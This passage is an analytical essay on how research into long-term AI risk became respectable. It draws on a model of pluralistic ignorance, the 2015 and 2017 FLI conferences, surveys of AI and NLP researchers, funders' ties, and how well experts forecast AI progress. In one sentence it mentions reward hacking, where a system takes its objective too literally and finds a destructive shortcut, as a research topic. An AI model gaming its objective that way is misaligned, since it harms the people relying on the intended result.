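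Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, offer a mathematical model of these processes. Each person can speak for a new norm (*x* = 1), speak against it (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0), and chooses whichever has the highest payoff:

*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

Here *b* is the material benefit of supporting the norm and *c* is the cost of speaking at all. The person's own attitude is *y*, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and *ỹ* is their belief about the group's average attitude. The weight *k*₁ is how much they care about being true to their own view, and *k*₂ is how much they care about fitting in.

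Take a researcher who mildly favours work on long-term risk (*y* = 0.4) but thinks that colleagues are fairly hostile to it (*ỹ* = −0.6). Set the cost of speaking at 0.3, both weights at 1 and the material benefit at zero. These numbers are invented, but they show how a conference and a grant could each work:

| Situation | Speak for | Speak against | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | −0.5 | −0.1 | **0** |
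| A conference persuades the researcher that colleagues are neutral (*ỹ* = 0) | **0.1** | −0.7 | 0 |
| Colleagues still seem hostile, but a grant is available (*b* = 0.6) | **0.1** | −0.7 | 0 |

At first the researcher says nothing. After either event, speaking in favour has the highest payoff. The researcher's private attitude stays at 0.4 throughout, so a survey would record no change.

In the model, people learn about the group only from those who speak. If 10% of researchers speak in favor of the subject, 5% speak against it and 85% say nothing, the visible average is (10 − 5) ÷ 15, or about +0.33, which looks like moderate support whatever the 85% think. A few more people speaking up can therefore change everyone's impression of the field.

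Gavrilets and colleagues also show that pluralistic ignorance can arise when nobody lies or keeps quiet, because beliefs about others' attitudes lag behind changes in those attitudes. If researchers closed a fifth of the gap between their impressions of colleagues' views and the actual views each year, about half of it would remain after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Researchers surveyed in 2016 might then have reported views that their colleagues would not attribute to them until much later.

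Private attitudes can also follow public behaviour. In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, people move their attitudes towards what they have said and what they hear others say. If that happened among AI researchers, the subject could have become acceptable around 2015 and private support risen afterwards. That would fit the increase in support between 2016 and 2022, but so would many other explanations, and Gavrilets and colleagues did not test their model on scientists.

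### The Asilomar conference of 2017

Scott Alexander attended the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. He thought the organisers had made superintelligence easier to approach by placing an afternoon on it among sessions on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs. Researchers could tell their friends they were going for the other topics. Once there, they heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo on AI safety research, and the audience applauded.

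Alexander wrote that the conference had created common knowledge that everyone thought such work worthwhile, and that this was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Nobody can know that an agreement exists if it doesn't, so he may have been describing only a common belief. But a common belief is enough for validity, and it can form without real agreement because people who clap out of politeness look the same as people who are convinced.

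This was one sympathetic visitor's half-joking account of a meeting held after the 2016 survey had closed. It can't show what happened in Puerto Rico two years earlier, but that conference had the same features. Its programme mixed long-term risk with economics and law, and Conn reported that essentially everyone there signed the open letter, on which each signer could see the other names. Even if no one in Puerto Rico changed their mind about the danger, many may have left with a different idea of what their colleagues would tolerate.

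### What researchers believed about each other

In 2016, Grace's team came closest to asking about colleagues when it asked respondents how much their views on timing differed from those of the typical AI researcher. More than half answered "not much". AI Impacts remarks that respondents did not seem to realise how much their predictions varied.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a median forecast of 28 years among respondents who had studied in China and 76 years among those who had studied in the United States. Two people with those forecasts can't both be close to the typical researcher's forecast. But half of any group falls between its lower and upper quartiles, so many of the respondents who said they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher could have been right if they took the phrase loosely. Others may have been comparing themselves with researchers they knew.

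The answers also can't reveal pluralistic ignorance, which requires most people to be wrong in the same direction. Respondents said how far their views were from the typical researcher's, but not whether they thought that researcher expected HLMI earlier or later than they did. Miller distinguishes pluralistic ignorance from the *false consensus effect*, people's tendency to assume that others resemble them. If optimists imagine a field of optimists and pessimists a field of pessimists, their errors cancel out across the group.

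*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) took a better question from philosophy and applied it to AI. The survey asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then asked them to predict what percentage of their peers would agree. The analysis covered 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible.

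AI researchers can badly misjudge each other's views. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but on average respondents expected 47% to agree. They were more accurate about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some 58% thought that understanding its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and predictions were about as evenly divided as opinions. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knew the subject was controversial.

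That conclusion may be too generous. Respondents picked one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and if they had all picked at random, the average prediction would have been 50%. Random guesses would therefore look accurate on average for a question that splits the field almost evenly. Individual predictions were poor, with an average error between 18 and 21 percentage points, depending on how confident people were. Those who called themselves completely confident did worst. Someone who said 50% every time would have been off by only about 15 points on the first 17 statements, but would have done less well on some of the later ones, where opinion was more lopsided.

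In the same survey, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. By then, concern in NLP was clearly not confined to a few eccentrics. Nobody had asked AI researchers to predict one another's views in 2013 or 2016, so we don't know whether they overestimated or underestimated one another's concern before the Puerto Rico conference. Such an error would have mattered because, as Michael and colleagues explain, a young researcher may avoid a topic they think is important if they expect reviewers to reject it.

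### What researchers were accepting

It is also unclear which subject might have gained acceptance. The 2016 survey defined safety research broadly enough to include interpretability and policy work, which a researcher could respect while dismissing long-term risk. Support for "AI safety" may therefore have risen partly because the term had come to cover work that people already approved of.

When the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016, the field's own associations distinguished the need for safety research from the prospect of superintelligence. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces several replies. AAAI wrote that research to make AI safer and more robust was urgently needed, and called for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It also said most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects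 of superintelligence, and warned against restricting research because of "false perceptions of threat". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a larger professional body, wrote that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive.

AAAI endorsed safety research while assuring the government that the best-known reason for it was doubtful. Treating this endorsement as acceptance of long-term risk would overstate AAAI's support.

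The same research could address long-term concerns and improve products. Bostrom's institute told the White House that four topics were especially promising for long-term concerns, including scalable oversight and reward hacking, which occurs when a system takes its objective too literally and finds a destructive shortcut. X, the laboratory formerly known as Google X, listed the same two topics because it expected them to lead to better and safer products. A student's decision to work on reward hacking therefore would not show which reason had persuaded them.

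According to Johnson, Dowd and Ridgeway, new practices often spread by first winning local acceptance, which happens when people can connect them to something their group already believes in. Others then adopt them more readily because they look established. Engineers already believed in reliable software, so research on long-term risk could become legitimate through its connection to that belief, even if the argument for the research did not. A survey that asked only about "safety research" would not distinguish acceptance of the research from acceptance of the argument.

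### Whether the survey answers miss the mood of the field

People who work in machine learning have objected that the surveys overstate the field's sympathy for concerns about long-term risk. In their experience, "safety" became respectable through its association with reliability and robustness, while colleagues continued to dismiss talk of superintelligence as science fiction. Answering a survey also has no consequences for the respondent, so a professor who agrees in an anonymous survey that Russell's argument points at an important problem may still advise a student not to write a thesis about it.

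This point has some merit, especially as most respondents in 2016 thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems. Online surveys also have well-known faults. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) lists low response rates, misunderstandings, inaccurate self-reporting and bad-faith answers. It adds that surveys are often the only way to study a large group's attitudes when people don't express them clearly in words or actions.

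The answers still refute the claim that no serious researcher was concerned. In 2016, 39% of those who read Russell's argument called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. The claim could be true only if nearly all of them misreported their opinions, and they had little to gain from doing so because the team had promised confidentiality.

The objection and the survey may both be right, because they describe different things. If researchers were hiding concern about long-term risk, we would expect derision in conversation and sympathy in an anonymous questionnaire. Someone who judges the field by its conversations is relying on what people are willing to say aloud, and Katz's fraternity members made the same mistake.

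### What would measure legitimacy

Measuring legitimacy is a persistent challenge across the social sciences, as *Operationalizing Legitimacy* notes. Validity is hard to observe because no single authority can announce what a field accepts. Bitektine and Haack argue that people infer it from the media, government and the courts, and from what those around them say and do. Researchers who wanted to know whether long-term risk had become a legitimate subject would have several kinds of evidence to look at:

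| Evidence | Useful comparison | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about colleagues | Predictions of peers' answers against their actual answers | People who are unsure guess near 50% |
| Peer review | Scores for the same paper when its introduction mentions long-term risk and when it mentions reliability | Reviewers may recognise the experiment |
| Hiring | Interviews offered to similar candidates who do and don't work on long-term risk | The candidates may differ in other ways |
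| Workshops | Proposals on the subject that conference organisers accept and reject | A sponsor can pay for a workshop that few people respect |
| Citations | References to the work by researchers outside the safety community | Critics cite papers too |

The experiment on peer review would come closest to a direct test, because reviewers would be randomly assigned an introduction. It would need a large sample. For example, if reviewers recommended 30% of papers framed around reliability and 20% of those framed around long-term risk, the team would need about 290 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

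It is too late to run that experiment on the reviewers of 2014. But conference programmes and citation databases survive, so anyone could still count workshops and references in the years before and after the Puerto Rico conference. An increase may only reflect more funding, since the FLI grants paid people to produce papers and attend workshops.

Eyal and Fu (2025) would object to judging legitimacy by beliefs at all. In *The Work of Legitimacy*, which is about law, they argue that a law's legitimacy comes from the work of the officials and experts who interpret it, apply it and make it defensible when someone challenges it, rather than from how many citizens believe it is fair.

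In science, too, a programme chair who accepts a workshop or a grant reviewer who defends a proposal does more for a topic's standing than an author who privately approves of it. The 2016 survey weighted all respondents equally, and those who replied had less experience and fewer citations than those who didn't, so it may have missed many of the people whose decisions determined what others could safely study. Eyal and Fu probably go too far in setting belief aside, at least for science, because a reviewer's private opinion must affect some of those decisions.

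### Surveys as credentials

The surveys could also confer legitimacy. Müller and Bostrom's invitation mentioned that the results would go into *Superintelligence*, and a book arguing that the world should take a strange-sounding danger seriously is more credible if it can report that AI experts see a substantial chance of it.

The second survey had similar connections. In their paper, Grace and colleagues thank Bostrom for inspiring the work, and his institute, Open Philanthropy and FLI for their support. Bostrom's institute gave Grace's project $8,700 to cover the period up to September 2015, and FLI gave it $49,310 for the following year. The survey took place in May and June 2016, during the FLI grant period, so one of the grants whose effect on opinion is in question helped support the team that later measured opinion.

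In a passage that MIRI reproduces, the White House's October 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* states that 80% of respondents to a survey of AI researchers believed general AI would eventually arrive, and that half gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. That date matches the overall median in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which was evidently the source. The description "AI researchers" does not show that most of the replies came from the two conference groups.

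The White House cited the survey as an example of a way to monitor the field, not as evidence of danger, and said that such surveys were most useful when repeated often enough to measure changes in judgement. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", although it recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Still, readers who see a subject mentioned in a government report can infer that officials consider it worth discussing, whatever those officials conclude about it. The mention came too late to affect the 2016 answers, but it could have affected later ones.

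Publishing survey results may also change what researchers believe their colleagues think. Haack and colleagues argue that revealing the true spread of opinion in a group can itself start a change if people had assumed a different spread. A researcher who read in 2017 that about half the respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more might have felt safer saying the same. This would be good if the figure was accurate, but if non-response bias had inflated it, the survey would have helped create an agreement that didn't yet exist, much as Alexander suspected the Asilomar conference had.

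These connections are a reason to check the surveys carefully, but they don't show that the results are wrong. FLI could not influence the 352 respondents' answers, and the 2016 invitation did not tell them the subject. The team also published findings that did not help its funders' cause, including that a majority thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems. Surveying enthusiasts for general AI would have been the easiest way to get alarming answers, but the team surveyed conference authors instead.

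Sponsors and sympathetic researchers have more influence over what a survey includes and how its results are described. In 2016 respondents read Russell's case for concern but no reply to it. The paper's heading on safety research presented a finding about opinion as a recommendation. Etzioni had the opposite interest, and he went further and drew a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. The best safeguard would have been for Grace and Etzioni to agree on the questions in advance and write up the answers together.

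### Whether agreement is evidence about the risk

Even a perfect survey of researchers' opinions would not show whether those opinions were right. AI researchers know more than most people about how these systems work and fail. But whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments behave, and on technology that doesn't exist yet. Building image classifiers gives researchers little practice in forecasting either.

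In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues discuss whether experts can reliably forecast AI progress. They cite a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolation. In their respondents' favour, they argue that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and that the average of many predictions is usually much better than one person's. They add that respondents expected AI to perform many of the survey's 32 narrow tasks within ten years, so readers could check how reliable the experts were.

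Forecasts for one task can now be compared with events. The task was to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, routinely and without help, and to come up with those theorems. The 31 people who considered it gave a median estimate of 43 years, which would be 2059. According to the raw figures from AI Impacts, those the team asked for probabilities put the median chance of this happening within ten years at 5%.

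In May 2026, ten years after the survey opened, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. That September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* Mathematicians had posed both problems, so neither result meets the part of the definition that requires coming up with theorems. But 2059 was much too late a forecast for machines doing mathematics at this level.

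The mistaken forecast by 31 people about when AI would prove theorems weakens one reason for inaction. If researchers underestimated the speed of progress in general as badly as they did in mathematics, those who ranked Russell's problem low because it seemed distant were relying on a mistake. But one bad forecast doesn't discredit all the others, or show that 5% was too low a probability for an extremely bad outcome.

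Averaging corrects individual errors only if they are at least partly independent. If *n* people's errors all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent people:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between respondents' opinions is just 0.1, 350 respondents provide about as much evidence as 10 independent opinions. Surveying thousands more would barely help, since the equivalent number of independent opinions can never exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation. Some correlation is almost certain, because AI researchers read the same papers, go to the same conferences and remember the same disappointments. Bitektine and Haack point out that people rely heavily on what others seem to think when forming their own judgements. To the extent that researchers became concerned because the subject had become respectable, their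 agreement would be evidence of its respectability but little evidence of the danger.

The same applies to agreement that there is nothing to worry about. The least concerned of Field's respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety, and their confidence would count for more if they had studied the arguments and found a flaw. But familiarity does not guarantee good judgement either, because people who already find an argument persuasive are more likely to study it.

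Researchers' opinions are some evidence about the risk, mainly because they show that people who understand the technology don't find the idea absurd. Grace wanted to combine them with other kinds of evidence. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she described looking through the history of technology for sudden jumps, to judge how likely one would be in AI. The largest her project had found was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which increased the power of explosives by about as much as 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The next largest, in high-temperature superconductors, equaled about a hundred years of progress. Jumps of that size seem to be rare. That is a reason to doubt that AI will make one, and it doesn't depend on how many researchers agree.
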